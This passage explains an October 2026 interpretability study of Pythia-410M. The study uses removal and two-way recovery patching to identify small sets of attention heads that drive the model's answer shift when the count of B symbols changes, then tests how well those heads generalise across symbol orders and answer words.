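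Li, Khargonekar and Shen's October 2026 study of Pythia-410M meets more of these requirements than most. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the model then chooses between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The effect is the change in the logit difference between the words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

Li and colleagues looked for small sets of heads that pass two tests at the last token of the prompt. The removal score is the share of the effect that disappears when they zero the heads. For the recovery score, they replace the heads' outputs with the average outputs from prompts with the other count. If $\Delta$ is the full effect and $\Gamma$ is the shift that the patch produces towards the other count, the score is

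$$1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

which penalises a patch that goes too far as well as one that falls short. They patch in both directions, from many Bs to few and from few to many, and compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery, average of both directions | Recovery, many Bs into few | Random heads, many Bs into few |
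|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.048 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.075 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.051 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.813 | 0.061 |

With the symbols in random order, about seven heads recover 0.82 of the effect. The random heads have a score for only one direction, in which they recover 0.06, compared with 0.81 for the original group.

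Patching in both directions also helps to exclude disruption. The comparison with random heads could not do this alone, because the chosen heads might just be in more sensitive places. Suppose the patch destroyed the heads' information and left the model with the same score whatever the count. If that score were 30 per cent of the way from the low-count score to the high-count score, the recovery would be 0.3 in one direction and 0.7 in the other. The average would be 0.5 for any score between the low-count and high-count scores, and lower for any score outside that range. All four measured averages are well above 0.5, so the replacement outputs must carry something that differs between the two counts and that the later computation uses.

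Some tests of prediction also support the heads' role. Li and colleagues kept the sets of heads fixed and tried other pairs of counts. In the random order, intervening on the heads still removed 0.79 of the effect and recovered 0.81. They then patched what the heads write and where they attend separately. For a representative set in the random order, patching only what the heads write recovered 0.85 of the effect, while patching only their attention recovered 0.18.

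What the heads carry is less clear. Changing the number of Bs also changes which positions they occupy. When Li and colleagues kept the counts equal and changed only the order, the model's preference still shifted, and the chosen heads accounted for most of that shift too. So "these heads carry the count" is too narrow a description. The heads also don't form a single counting mechanism that works for every arrangement. When sets of eight heads chosen for one order were tested on another, recovery scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, where a negative score is worse than no patch.

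The choice of answer words also matters. Heads chosen using "various" and "successful" as the answer words recovered 0.81 of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 0.43 when they were "cat" and "dog". Across 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words, the fixed sets of heads reached both the 0.85 removal threshold and the 0.70 recovery threshold in just 6 per cent. This suggests that part of what the heads do is tied to producing particular answers.

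The same doubt applies to the test on written reports. Zeroing the eight heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy there by 8.2 points, while zeroing eight heads chosen on the reports lowered it by 15.2. The symbol prompts and the reports both required a "yes" or "no" answer. The shared heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or may only help write the answer after other parts of the model have weighed it. Li and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish these explanations. All the interventions that worked were at the last token, and patching the same heads at the positions of the symbols had almost no effect. The study therefore locates a late stage of the computation but doesn't show where the model gathers the evidence.
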